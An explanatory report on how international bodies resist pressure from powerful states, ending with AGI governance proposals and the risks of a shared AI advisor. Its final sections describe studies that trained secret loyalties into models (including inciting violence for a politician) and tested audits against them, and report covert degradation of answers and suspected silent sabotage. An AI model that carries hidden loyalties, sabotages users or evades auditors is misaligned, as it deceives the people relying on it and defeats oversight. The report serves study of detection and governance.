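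To test this, Lall used ratings that five donor governments (Australia, Britain, Denmark, the Netherlands and Sweden) gave to 53 organizations. Most of the ratings covered whether an organization achieved its goals and used its money well, and the two largest sets also covered how accountable it was to the people it affected. The five sets mostly agreed with one another and fairly well with surveys that included developing countries, which makes it less likely that donors simply gave high marks to organizations that served their own interests.

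Lall then scored each organization's independence on six criteria. An organization scored higher if its staff proposed policies, drafted the budget and set the governing body's agenda. It also scored higher if the governing body decided by majority, so that no state had a veto, and if it got some of its income from non-governmental donors and its own earnings. He calculated the score twice, once from the organizations' written rules and once from their financial accounts and a survey of their heads.

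The scores for independence on paper and independence in practice had a correlation of only 0.35, and only independence in practice predicted performance. Each extra point of independence in practice was associated with an average performance rating 0.11 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. For independence on paper, the difference was 0.02, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Lall argues that this is because nobody can force governments to respect an organization's rules once those rules become inconvenient for them.

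Lall illustrates this with two UN bodies in Rome that deal with hunger, the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the World Food Programme (WFP). Each had about 4,000 staff with wide formal powers. At the FAO, committees of government delegates took over the drafting of programmes and budgets, and the governing bodies decided by consensus although the constitution called for majority votes. WFP staff kept their powers, and during the Cold War they won approval for food projects in Cuba, Ethiopia, Nicaragua and Vietnam despite informal opposition from the United States, historically the largest donor. Studies he cites found that WFP aid followed recipients' needs and had little to do with donors' political interests. Among fifty organizations, the WFP had the eighth-highest rating and the FAO the fifth-lowest.

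Lall attributes much of the difference to alliances with charities, companies and other international bodies. Partners that benefit from an organization's work have a reason to defend it. They can lobby governments at home, publicize interference and contribute money. Such support requires a working relationship, but 58 percent of the FAO's partnerships were purely symbolic. Technical work also protects staff, because governments find it hard to rewrite proposals they only partly understand.

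The direction of cause and effect is uncertain, since governments may give successful organizations more freedom. Lall tries to rule this out by using the technical difficulty of an organization's work to predict its independence. That method is valid only if technical difficulty affects performance in no other way, but expert staff may do better work whether or not they are independent. The heads who answered the survey may also have exaggerated their own independence. A high rating also does not prove that an organization is free of capture. World Bank staff have considerable discretion, and they seem to use some of it to favour friends of the United States.

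Lall's *Making International Institutions Work* (2023) extends the research to 54 institutions and concludes that formal rules give little protection, particularly against powerful states. Staff protect themselves through "a combination of alliances and stealth", where stealth means doing work that governments find hard to monitor. But stealth also hides favours to the dominant member from everyone else. Alliances have limits too. The United States provided nearly half of the World Food Programme's money in 2024, and in 2025 the programme expected its income to fall by 40 percent, which was more than its partners could make up.

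### Trade rulings that took effect by default

The World Trade Organization (WTO), founded in 1995, built its dispute system around an automatic rule. A member that thinks another has broken the trade rules can ask for a panel of experts to judge the case. Until December 2019, either side could appeal to the Appellate Body, which had seven judges, three of whom heard each case. The ruling then took effect unless every WTO member, including the winner, agreed to reject it. Under the trade agreement that preceded the WTO, a ruling needed every member's consent, so the loser could block it alone. The WTO also made retaliation nearly automatic, so a winner could raise tariffs on a loser that did not comply.

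The United States lost most of the WTO cases that other members brought against it, as defendants there usually do, and it often complied with the rulings. In November 2003 the Appellate Body ruled against President George W. Bush's tariffs on imported steel. He lifted them the next month, before the European Union could retaliate against some $2 billion of American exports. After losing a case over cotton subsidies, the United States settled with Brazil in 2014 by changing some of its programmes and paying Brazilian cotton growers $300 million.

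Compliance was incomplete, however. In November 2026 the United States was still filing progress reports on a case about Japanese steel that it had lost in 2001, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). Compliance in the steel and cotton cases was also partly due to the threat of retaliation, but a small country could not threaten much. Antigua won a case over American restrictions on online gambling in 2005, but it bought too little from the United States for its tariffs to matter.

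### How one member emptied the appeals body

Members could not easily stop a ruling, but any one of them could block a judge's appointment, because appointments needed everyone's consent. Judges served for four years and could serve a second term if no member objected. In 2016 the Obama administration blocked a second term for Seung Wha Chang of South Korea because it disliked rulings he had taken part in. From 2017 the Trump administration blocked every appointment. On 11 December 2019 only one judge remained, too few to hear an appeal.

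Howse notes in *Unappealable but not Unappealing* that the Biden administration did not lift the block. The United States says the judges created obligations members had never negotiated, and it has listed 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. Some other governments shared parts of this complaint. Members could have corrected the judges by adopting their own interpretation of the rules, but this takes a three-quarters majority and they have never done it. But the block went much further than the complaint, because it removed appeals in every case, including those where nobody accused the judges of overreach.

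A state that loses before a WTO panel can now appeal to an Appellate Body that has no judges, so the ruling never takes effect. In practice, the loser has regained the veto it had before 1995. In February 2026 the United States blocked new appointments for the 95th time and also appealed a ruling against its own clean-energy tax credits to the empty body (Kanth 2026, *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*). Other members do the same. The European Union, which wants the body restored, appealed a ruling in Indonesia's favour in 2025, as Third World Network reported.

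In November 2026 Brazil asked the WTO for a panel on American tariffs of 25 and 12.5 percent. The United States objected, which delays a panel but cannot prevent one if Brazil asks again. If Brazil then wins, the United States can keep the ruling from taking effect by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no members. At the same meeting, Colombia, on behalf of 132 members, made the 102nd proposal to start filling the vacancies, and the United States again refused. Snapback had a similar weakness, since the sanctions on Iran returned automatically but the experts who monitor them still had to be appointed.

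Other WTO members might have been able to appoint judges by outvoting the United States. The WTO's founding agreement allows majority votes when consensus fails, and the trade lawyer Pieter Jan Kuijper proposed this approach in 2017. The members did not try it, probably because the WTO almost never votes and the United States might have left.

Some WTO members set up a substitute in 2020, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement. Its participants agree to take appeals against one another to arbitrators, which the WTO's existing rules allow without other members' consent. By October 2025 it had 58 members with 59.5 percent of world trade, according to Alchempro's *EU welcomes Vietnam to WTO's alternative arbitration arrangement* (2025). Barbados later became the sixtieth (Nation News' *Barbados joins temporary mechanism designed to resolve trade disputes*). The European Union,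 China, Japan and Britain belong. The arrangement has preserved binding appeals among its participants, although they had used it for only two full appeals by late 2025. The United States has not joined, so the arrangement does not restrain it.

### The International Criminal Court under sanctions

The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague, which opened in 2002, tries individuals for genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes. Its 125 member states elect 18 judges and a chief prosecutor for single terms of nine years, and no state can veto a candidate. The prosecutor can open an investigation without a government's request if the judges approve.

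When governments negotiated the International Criminal Court's treaty in 1998, the United States wanted the Security Council to control which cases went ahead. That would have let any permanent member block a case. Under the treaty they adopted, a case can go ahead unless the Council passes a resolution to suspend it, for a year at a time. A permanent member that wants to protect an ally therefore needs eight other votes and no veto from the other four permanent members.

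The ICC can also try citizens of non-members for crimes committed on a member's territory. It issued a warrant for Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, in March 2023 over the deportation of Ukrainian children, and one for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, in November 2024 over the war in Gaza. Russia, Israel, China and the United States are not members. The American government argues that the court has no authority over citizens of states that never joined. The court's defenders reply that any state may try foreigners for crimes on its own soil and can pass that right to an international court. President Biden called the warrant for Putin justified and the one for Netanyahu outrageous, although the court claimed territorial jurisdiction in both cases.

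As a non-member, the United States could not vote on the court's judges or withhold dues, so it turned to sanctions. By August 2026 it had sanctioned nine of the 18 judges, both deputy prosecutors, the former chief prosecutor and another prosecution lawyer, according to ABC News' *ICC slams US decision to sanction court's president, prosecution lawyer*. The sanctions freeze any American assets these people have and largely cut them off from international banking, because most large banks depend on the American financial system. The United States imposed some of the sanctions in response to particular decisions, as in December 2025, when it sanctioned two judges after the court refused to halt the Gaza investigation (Dutch Caribbean News).

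On 9 October 2026 the United States sanctioned the International Criminal Court (ICC) itself and gave American companies six months to end their business with it. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said, "Either the ICC will end its threats, or we will end the ..." (Lee, 2026, *US hits International Criminal Court with sweeping sanctions*). The State Department presented the six months as time for the court's members to address American concerns, according to Jimenez Martinez (2026) in *Regret Is Not a Defence*.

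The members have conceded little so far. On 7 December they unanimously created a contact group of up to eleven states to seek an end to the sanctions, but they did not adopt American demands to limit the court's power to investigate political and military leaders. The group cannot take decisions for the other members (Reuters' *ICC states adopt resolution for trying to mitigate or delay US sanctions* (2026)).

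The judges also seem to have withstood the pressure over Gaza, refusing to halt that investigation after the United States had sanctioned six of their colleagues. The court's record on Afghanistan is less reassuring. In 2020 the first Trump administration sanctioned the then prosecutor, Fatou Bensouda, for investigating possible crimes there by American forces, among others. President Biden lifted those sanctions in April 2021. That September her successor, Karim Khan, set aside the American part of the investigation, saying that he had limited resources and that the crimes of the Taliban and Islamic State were graver. Judges have since closed that part, according to a headline accompanying the Reuters report. Khan's reasons were plausible, but his decision gave the United States what it wanted, and we cannot tell from the sequence of events whether the sanctions influenced him.

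### The Global Fund's divided board

The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, founded in 2002, has both independent experts and a board split into two voting groups. Donors have ten of the board's twenty votes, including one for private companies and one for foundations. Developing countries have seven, and charities and people affected by the diseases have three. If the board cannot reach consensus, a motion needs two thirds of the votes in each group of ten, so donors cannot outvote recipients. The United States has one vote, although it has given about a third of the money.

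A Technical Review Panel of independent experts assesses each country's request and recommends to the board whether to fund it. The board can reject the panel's advice, but a donor that wanted money for a friendly government would have to persuade the experts or get the board to overrule them, which would leave a record.

In November 2004 the United States wanted to postpone a new round of grants until the Fund had more money. The board went ahead with the round, and the United States stayed in the Fund and kept paying. This is a modest success, since the disagreement was about timing and no ally's interests were at stake.

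The Fund has no comparable protection against a loss of money. In 2025 it cut $1.43 billion from grants it had already agreed to, because it could not be sure that donors would pay what they had promised. That November the United States pledged $4.6 billion for the next three years, down from $6 billion in the previous round. The United States was cutting most of its foreign aid at the time, so the smaller pledge doesn't look like punishment for a board decision. American law caps the country's share of contributions at a third. Congress meant the cap to make other donors pay more, but it also keeps the Fund from relying even more heavily on the United States.

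### Which protections have worked

These cases suggest a pattern in which independent bodies resist a powerful state on individual decisions, and the state then attacks their appointments, funding or staff.

| Body | What the United States opposed | How it responded | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| WTO Appellate Body | Rulings on its duties and subsidies | Blocked all appointments from 2017 | The body stopped working in 2019 |
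| ICC | Investigations in Afghanistan and Gaza | Sanctions in 2020 and from 2025 | The court continued the Gaza case but dropped the one on American forces |
| World Food Programme | Food projects in Soviet allies | Informal opposition | The projects went ahead |
| Global Fund | A new round of grants in 2004 | Argued for delay | The round went ahead |

The pattern fits the two courts but not the two aid bodies, probably because the courts threatened more important interests, such as American trade law and the liberty of soldiers and allied leaders. Stone would expect this, because in his theory a dominant state overrides an organization only when it has a great deal at stake. Four cases are too few to establish this explanation, and successful quiet resistance is less likely to become public than an open attack.

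Appointment rules have made the clearest difference. The ICC still has its 18 judges because no single state can block their election, whereas the Appellate Body, where one state could block appointments, lost all of its judges. Single terms also help, because a government cannot punish a judge by refusing a second term, as the United States did to Chang. As a further safeguard, judges at the International Court of Justice, which settles disputes between states, stay in office until they are replaced. Under such a rule, blocking appointments would not have emptied the Appellate Body. But where appointments need consensus, the rule would also let a state keep a judge it likes by blocking a successor. These rules also do not protect an official whom most members will abandon, as happened to José Bustani at the chemical weapons agency.

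Protection against financial pressure is weaker. Outside partners and a wide range of donors can soften a cut, but they did not protect the WFP or the Global Fund in 2025. The ICC prepared for sanctions by paying staff three months' salary in advance, which gave it some time. American courts have provided limited relief. In July 2025 a federal judge in Maine stopped the government from enforcing the sanctions order against two American human rights advocates who worked with the court. Three ICC judges filed a lawsuit in June 2026, according to The Express Tribune, and Human Rights Watch's *US Sanctions 2 More International Criminal Court Officials* (2026) describes another that Human Rights Watch and three other organizations filed that August. The period for ending business with the court expires on 7 April 2027. After that, the court will depend on the willingness of banks and suppliers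 outside the United States to keep serving it.

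## Voting rules proposed for a jointly controlled advanced AI

No group of governments has yet agreed to share control of an advanced AI, but researchers have drafted rules for doing so, some of them copied from existing organizations. The most detailed draft is Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which weights votes by investment, adds a separate count of founding states, and gives those states switches and keys to the machines. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The plan's author expects many of the specifics to be wrong, and Forethought published the plan as unfinished work.

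### Who would own Forethought's project

Nine states would found the project. Five of them, the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, already share intelligence in the Five Eyes alliance. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are essential to the supply of advanced chips. Taiwan is essential too, but the plan leaves it out of the founding group so that China might be willing to join later. China, the European Union and large companies could buy shares as non-founding members.

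The project would hire one or more existing AI companies and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than those companies would otherwise attempt. Members would agree not to train very large models elsewhere without the project's approval. Other countries could remain "in good standing" by making a similar promise and not attacking members. In return, they would get a share of the profits and access to some models. Any country that refused would lose all AI-related trade.

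| Holder | Share of equity | Does it carry votes? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The other eight founders together | 15% | Yes |
| Countries in good standing | 10% | Unclear |
| Non-founding members, who buy in stages | 23% | Yes for countries, no for companies |

Most decisions would need a simple majority of the votes, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. These decisions include choosing the company that builds the AI, limiting what values and loyalties the AI may have, deploying a model, releasing its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and amending the treaty.

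### Working out the votes

A major decision needs the support of six of the nine founders (two thirds), so the United States needs five of the other eight to join it. Its four Five Eyes partners would not be enough. Any four of the other founders can block a major decision, so the four that supply chips could do so together. No major decision could pass without the United States, because everyone else combined has at most 48 percent of the votes.

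The table applies Coleman's measures of power to the 512 possible line-ups of the founders, assuming that no one else has votes yet.

| | Ordinary decisions | Major decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Combinations that can pass a decision | 50% | 18% |
| US power to initiate | 100% | 22% |
| US power to prevent | 100% | 100% |
| Each other founder's power to initiate | 0% | 8% |
| Each other founder's power to prevent | 0% | 38% |

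On major decisions, then, the other founders would have real power to stop things, though little power to start them.

That power comes almost entirely from the count of founders. The two-thirds vote would be a stronger check if all 100 percentage points of equity carried votes. The United States would then need 14.7 more points. The other eight founders have only 15 between them, so without support from non-founding members, it would need nearly all of them.

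But companies' shares carry no votes. If companies bought the full 23 percent, only 77 percent of shares would carry votes, and the American 52 percent would make up 67.5 percent of those votes, just over two thirds. Companies would need to hold at least 22 percent for the American share to reach two thirds, or 12 percent if the 10 percent for countries in good standing carries no votes either. That 10 percent probably would not carry votes, because the draft treaty lists influence over decisions as a benefit for members but not for non-members.

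The same thing would happen at the start, before anyone has bought the 23 percent. If unsold shares carry no votes, the United States would begin with at least 52 of 77 points. It could then meet the two-thirds requirement alone while the project chose its company and set the first limits on the AI's values, and the count of founders would be the only check on it.

The plan's draft treaty text requires two thirds of the votes for major decisions but omits the founders' agreement as a condition. The United States could therefore make every major decision alone whenever the votes cast totaled 78 points or fewer, and it could also amend the treaty. The omission is probably a mistake, since the plan's summary states the condition clearly, but governments would be signing the treaty text.

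The plan also does not specify who decides whether a question is major. If that were itself an ordinary decision, the United States would decide it. The list of major decisions includes deploying a model but not using it inside the project before deployment, and it omits appointments and security rules. The board would seat only countries with more than 1 percent of the investment. If the eight smaller founders divided their 15 percent in proportion to the size of their economies, New Zealand would have about 0.2 percent and no seat, although its agreement would count as much as Germany's on a major decision.

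### Switches and split keys

Half of the project's computing would be in the United States and half in other founding states. To deter the United States from seizing the machines once they had produced AGI, the leaders of every founding state would have access to switches that shut the data centres down. The plan leaves open whether one founder could use them alone. The author doubts that the United States would accept the switches, and offers a milder version in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only those.

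The project would also encrypt the model weights and distribute parts of them among the founders, so that nobody could unlock them unless two thirds of the founders agreed. Mathematicians have had a method for this kind of rule since 1979, when Adi Shamir published one. To require six founders out of nine, the project would choose a random polynomial of degree five,

f(x) = K + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵

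where K is the key to the weights, and give each founder the value of f at a different point. Six points determine the polynomial and so reveal K. With only five points, every value of K remains equally possible. (In practice the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large prime number.)

This rule distributes power differently from the votes. The United States can block any major decision with its 52 percent of the votes, but if each founder holds one part of the key, six of the other eight could unlock the weights without the United States. Releasing the weights this way would break the treaty, which requires two thirds of the votes for a release.

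### Why the United States would get a majority

Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) argues for leaving the United States in control of most decisions, mainly on grounds of feasibility. The United States leads in AI and could go on alone or leave the work to its companies, so it would join only if it kept that control. The series argues that other countries would get most of the benefit of an international project from influence over a few important decisions. It is especially concerned with keeping any single country from controlling superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. In return for sharing influence, the United States would gain money, foreign researchers and a secure supply of chips. If these gains were not enough, its partners could form a bloc before negotiating and threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment.

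The second reason is speed. A small group can reach agreement sooner than a large one, and a project in which one member decides ordinary questions is less likely to fall behind its competitors.

Speed is a good argument for having one decision-maker, but that need not be the United States. A director whom the founders appointed by a double majority could settle ordinary questions just as fast. The case for an American majority therefore depends on the argument from feasibility. Nobody can test that argument in advance, and great powers have an incentive to exaggerate what they need, as they had in 1945 over the Security Council veto.

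An ally that would otherwise have no influence still gains from holding a quarter of a blocking minority. The plan offers China less. Even if China bought all 23 percent of the shares on sale, it would need more than 10 further percentage points to block a major decision and would have no vote in the founders' count. The author concedes that the arrangement is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population, but thinks it may be the only feasible way to give other countries any say.

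The plan's rules are interim, and members would have to replace them within five years of achieving AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. This follows the example of Intelsat, where the United States accepted a smaller share of the votes after nine years.

### A company that anyone can buy into

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes using company law instead of a treaty. One or more companies, probably American, would develop AGI and sell shares to investors around the world. Foreign governments could also buy shares, perhaps up to 20 percent for any one country. Bostrom argues that investors already trust property law, the companies already exist, and private money would spare governments the cost.

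However, voting power could differ sharply from ownership. As an illustration, Bostrom suggests three classes of shares with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each. Anyone could buy the one-vote shares, while the others might be open only to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI, and the 1,000-vote shares could go to "key parties" as founders' shares. Suppose a company has a million shares, of which 1,000 carry 1,000 votes each and the rest carry one. The 1,000-vote shares have 1,000,000 votes in total and the others have 999,000, so whoever holds the 1,000-vote shares controls the company while owning a thousandth of it. A country that bought 20 percent of the company in one-vote shares would have 10 percent of the votes.

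Bostrom says that votes should ideally be spread widely, and he defends the model as fairer than a project owned by the American government. He puts the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 for perfect equality to 1 when one person has everything, at about 0.90 to 0.92 for world stock ownership and 0.96 for an American national project. The comparison is fair for profits, but it doesn't hold for control if the company issues shares like those in his example.

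The host government would have final authority over safety and could forbid a product or stop development altogether. Bostrom therefore describes a kind of dual veto, in which nothing happens unless both the company and the government want it. Other governments could vote their shares, regulate sales in their own markets, or, as a last resort, seize data centres on their territory.

Countries might also hold keys. Bostrom imagines that each of M countries regularly sends a signed message to the American data centres, which keep running as long as at least N messages arrive. If nine countries had keys and any six could halt the machines, N would be four, because six silent countries leave only three messages. Three objecting countries could not halt the machines. Under Forethought's rule for the weights, four founders can prevent an unlocking by refusing to take part. The two rules have different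 defaults, because encrypted weights stay locked until enough countries agree to open them, whereas Bostrom's data centres keep running until enough countries stop sending messages.

### Rules that expire

In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose that each powerful AI chip carry a tamper-resistant security processor that makes it obey a common set of rules, wherever the chip is and whoever owns it. States would vote on changes to those rules, not on how to run a particular model.

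In the basic version of Aarne and Petrie's proposal, a few major states or blocs must all sign each change, so any of them can veto it. This prevents a majority from writing a rule that slows down the chips used mainly by one state. But it also means that no restriction can pass unless the signatory least worried about the risks accepts it. The alternative is to require k votes out of n, and then a state needs n − k + 1 votes to block a change alone. Aarne and Petrie give n − k, which is one too few. They expect major states to insist on having enough votes to block changes alone.

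Each set of rules would expire after perhaps three months, and chips that had not received a new set would shut down. Expiry forces everyone to update, but combined with a veto it would let one state shut down the world's AI chips by refusing to sign. Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest that a majority of signatories could extend the existing rules. With only three signatories, two could still refuse an extension and make demands of the third. Another solution is for chips to fall back on permanent rules that allow ordinary uses but not research on more powerful AI. Aarne and Petrie warn that it would be hard to include such a fallback in early versions of the technology. They also consider keeping the full veto, on the grounds that research on more powerful AI may endanger everyone and should continue only while all the major powers consent.

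### Projects on other models

Some proposals are modeled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, where each member country has one vote, although richer countries pay more. Bostrom accepts that a CERN for AI might be fairer and more acceptable to several great powers than an American project, but he doubts that it could work as fast as a company or keep secrets when its staff came from many countries.

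*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a partnership without the United States or China, modelled partly on CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus. It estimates that the United States has about 75 percent of the world's AI computing power and China about 15 percent. A few core facilities would do most of the partnership's computing, with help from computers elsewhere in the member states. Appointed managers would run the project under the members' oversight, to avoid the delays of consensus. The blueprint sets no voting rule and leaves such choices to the founders. Excluding the two strongest states removes the most obvious dominant members, but the partnership would still need American chips, so the United States could obstruct it without having a vote.

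A project under the United Nations would include nearly every state. Forethought thinks it less feasible and fears deadlock in the Security Council. Bostrom doubts that the countries with the money and the technology would agree to it. Neither sets out a voting rule for it. Any of the five permanent members could block a decision if the Council controlled the project, but not if the General Assembly did.

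*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes joint control of a ban rather than of an AI. Training runs above 10²⁴ operations would be illegal, and any cluster more powerful than sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to be in a monitored facility. An Executive Council would govern the agreement. Its initial members would be the United States and China, and other powerful states might join later. With two equal members, even a simple majority requires both. Deadlock is less of a problem here because the ban stays in place if the two cannot agree to relax it, though they would also have to agree to tighten it.

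| Proposal | Who can act | Who can block | Who hosts the machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought, ordinary decisions | The United States alone | The United States alone | Half in the United States, half in other founding states |
| Forethought, major decisions | The United States and five other founders, with two thirds of the votes | The United States, or any four other founders | The same |
| Bostrom | The company, within the host state's laws | The company or the host government, and possibly a large group of states with keys | Mainly the host state, with some data centres abroad |
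| Aarne and Petrie, basic version | All signatories together | Any signatory | Whoever owns the chips |
| Abecassis and colleagues | Appointed managers under member oversight | Left to the founders | Member states |
| Scher and colleagues | The United States and China together | Either of them | Monitored facilities in many countries |

### What governments have agreed

Official agreements do not go nearly as far as these proposals. According to ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the United States and China set up a dialogue in September 2026 "to exchange views on risks and benefits" of advanced AI and agreed to open a channel for reporting incidents. The next exchange is due by November. Either country can leave the dialogue, and each keeps control of its own AI systems.

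Two months earlier, 29 countries including China, Russia, Indonesia and Pakistan had signed an agreement to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai (Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). Its stated purpose, to promote cooperation and make AI beneficial, safe and fair, does not require members to pool computers or models. UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed it, saying "Every nation needs a seat at the table" (Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, 2026). The United States is not among the founding members that Xinhua names.

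## Whether any design would hold for a shared superhuman advisor

No group of states has shared an AI advisor better than any human expert, so any forecast of how the members would behave is an inference from other organizations. Researchers do have direct evidence for two narrower claims, that an operator can weaken an AI's answers for some users without those users noticing, and that auditors only sometimes find a loyalty that someone has deliberately trained into a model.

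### What sets an advisor apart

Loans leave records that economists can study for decades, but an operator could question the advisor in private and act on the answer, leaving only an entry in a log that the operator keeps. The operator could also give some members worse answers than others.

Anthropic has already done something similar to its customers. In June 2026 it released Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that made it less useful for developing advanced AI, such as work on training pipelines or chip designs, according to The News International's *Anthropic explains why Claude Fable 5's safety guardrails were invisible* (2026). *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage* (Breunig, 2026) quotes the company's own description of the model, which states that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user". The company could rewrite a user's prompt, shift the model's internal activity or slightly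 retrain it. Anthropic apologized two days after the release, and it dropped the policy (Dent, *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work*, 2026). The episode is good evidence that an operator can weaken answers for one group, but it doesn't show how long users would take to notice, because Anthropic had disclosed the policy itself.

In November 2026, after the policy had ended, users accused Claude of silently sabotaging their machine-learning projects. Anthropic had openly trained its newest model, Fable 5.2, to be no better at some kinds of AI research than an earlier one, and Breunig suggests that a model acting on its own initiative can also look like sabotage. A state that got a poor answer from a shared advisor would have the same difficulty telling sabotage from an announced limit or an ordinary mistake. Asking the advisor would not settle the matter because,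 as Breunig warns, a model's apology is not evidence of anything. By contrast, IMF staff could describe American pressure over Egypt's loans when Bessma Momani interviewed them.

Answers are also easy to copy, so a member can pass the same one to any number of friends, whereas money lent to one country is not available to another. If a thief copies the model's weights, the owners may not notice, because the original stays in place.

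A single decision may also have much higher stakes. Even the $17.8 billion loan to Mexico in 1995 did not change the balance of power among the IMF's members. An answer that explained how to disable another state's nuclear deterrent, or how to build a far better AI, might change the balance among the states sharing the advisor, though nobody knows whether one answer could have such an effect. Forethought notes that AGI has more important military uses than Intelsat's satellites had, and that armed forces built separate satellite systems, so Intelsat's members shared only the less sensitive part of the technology. A general advisor would be difficult to divide in the same way.

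### How each kind of influence would carry over

The mechanisms in this part all have precedents in other organizations, but their application to an advisor is inference.

A veto over questions would reveal information even before anyone used the veto. Suppose that each major member could block questions that threaten its security, and a small state wanted to ask how to protect its power grid from a large neighbour with a veto. Submitting the question would show the neighbour what the small state fears. If the neighbour blocked the question, the small state would get no answer, which would favour whichever state has better experts or a better AI of its own. After a few refusals, small states would stop submitting such questions, and new vetoes would no longer appear in the record, just as threatened vetoes don't at the Security Council. Members could keep their questions secret instead, but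 then nobody could block a question about making a biological weapon.

A veto over new versions of the advisor would work like Russia's and America's votes on the mission in Western Sahara, whose mandate was about to expire. If each version needed yearly approval, a state with a good AI of its own could shut down the shared one by withholding its consent. If versions instead stayed in use until members replaced them, a state that benefited from a flaw in the current version could block the fix.

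Weighting votes by computing power would favour one state even more than the IMF's weighting by money does. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that the United States has about 75 percent of the world's AI computing power. Votes in proportion to that share would give it more than a two-thirds majority, and adding basic votes on the IMF's scale would lower its share only to about 71 percent. The distribution of computing power can also change much faster than IMF quotas, which take years to revise. A member that used the advisor to design better chips could gain more votes, then use them to secure better access to the advisor.

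A dominant member could easily trade the advisor's answers for votes. For example, it could put a small state's question about a crop disease to the advisor ahead of others, or pass on an answer it already had. The dominant member would give up very little, and the favour would not appear in the aid statistics that Kuziemko and Werker used to estimate the value of a Security Council seat. Forethought proposes offering "cheap restricted" access to countries that agree not to train the most powerful models themselves. That is a reasonable incentive for safety, but if a simple majority could decide which countries had kept their promise, the United States could use the same access to reward countries that voted with it.

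The influence powerful members now have over an organization's staff would become influence over the advisor's operator. Clark and Dolan suspect that World Bank staff favour friends of the United States without being asked to. An operator's engineers would choose the training examples and decide which answers to reward. If most of the engineers came from one country, they could slant the advisor towards that country's view of a border dispute, also without being asked. That slant would affect the answers every member receives, whereas a loan officer's habits affect only a few borrowers at a time.

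Finally, a state that hosts the machines can seize them. It could use an emergency law, a court order or soldiers, and its partners might learn of it late. Bostrom notes that only a handful of congressional leaders knew of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, and that Vice President Truman learned of it only after Roosevelt's death. He proposes laws and treaties against nationalization, and data centres in several countries. He also hopes wide share ownership would give powerful people inside the host state a personal reason to defend the company's property. These measures would discourage a seizure, but a government that expected a decisive advantage might go ahead anyway.

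### Whether auditors can find a hidden loyalty

A secret loyalty is a trained tendency to advance one party's interests while seeming to behave normally. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) gave three small open models such a loyalty. They trained the models to encourage users with extreme views to commit violence or sabotage that would help a particular politician, and otherwise to refuse or behave normally. In new test conversations, the models acted on the loyalty about 70 percent of the time when the user held such views and that politician stood to gain. They did so at most once in 40 conversations when the user did not hold such views, and at most once in 100 when a different politician stood to gain.

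Lamerton and Roger then tried to expose the loyalty with five kinds of prompt, including direct questions and tricks that make a model complete a half-written confession.

| What the auditor knew | Attempts that exposed the loyalty |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden aims | 0% |
| Models can be secretly loyal to someone | 0% |
| When the loyalty would appear, but not whom it served | 0% |
| Whom it served, but not when it would appear | 0 to 17%, depending on the model and the method |

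An auditor who knew the beneficiary could therefore have succeeded by asking often enough, at least with the easier models. The rate never exceeded about 3 percent for models whose training mixed the loyalty with more ordinary conversations.

A shared advisor would be easier to test for hidden loyalty because it has few likely beneficiaries. Lamerton and Roger suggest testing each possible beneficiary under each condition, but warn that the number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable. At the 20 conversations they used per test, nine founding states and a thousand conditions would require 180,000 conversations, which a group of governments could probably afford. But a saboteur could choose a condition that was not on the list. The auditor would also need a clean model for comparison, because some untrained models gave answers that looked loyal.

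Checking the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had another AI rate how worrying each of 100 training conversations seemed. When one in eight conversations was poisoned, seven received the highest rating, and five of those were poisoned. When one in 32 was poisoned, three received the highest rating, and one of those was poisoned. These numbers are tiny, and other research suggests that a skilled attacker can write poisoned data that looks harmless. Still, the result implies that members should demand access to the training data as well as the right to question the finished model.

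Auditors did somewhat better in a larger test. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and taught them not to confess. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. An AI agent investigated each model and could make ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The guesses included the right answer 35.5 percent of the time with ordinary conversation and 58 percent with the best tool, but averaged only 22.2 percent on the models hardest to audit.

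Another of the 14 behaviours resembles capture more closely. Some models gave only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this through ordinary conversation, but with a tool that made the model write the user's side, it identified the favouritism in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. The tool worked because the model invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic. Auditors can thus sometimes find unequal treatment even when they don't know who benefits, provided the operator lets them use the model in unusual ways.

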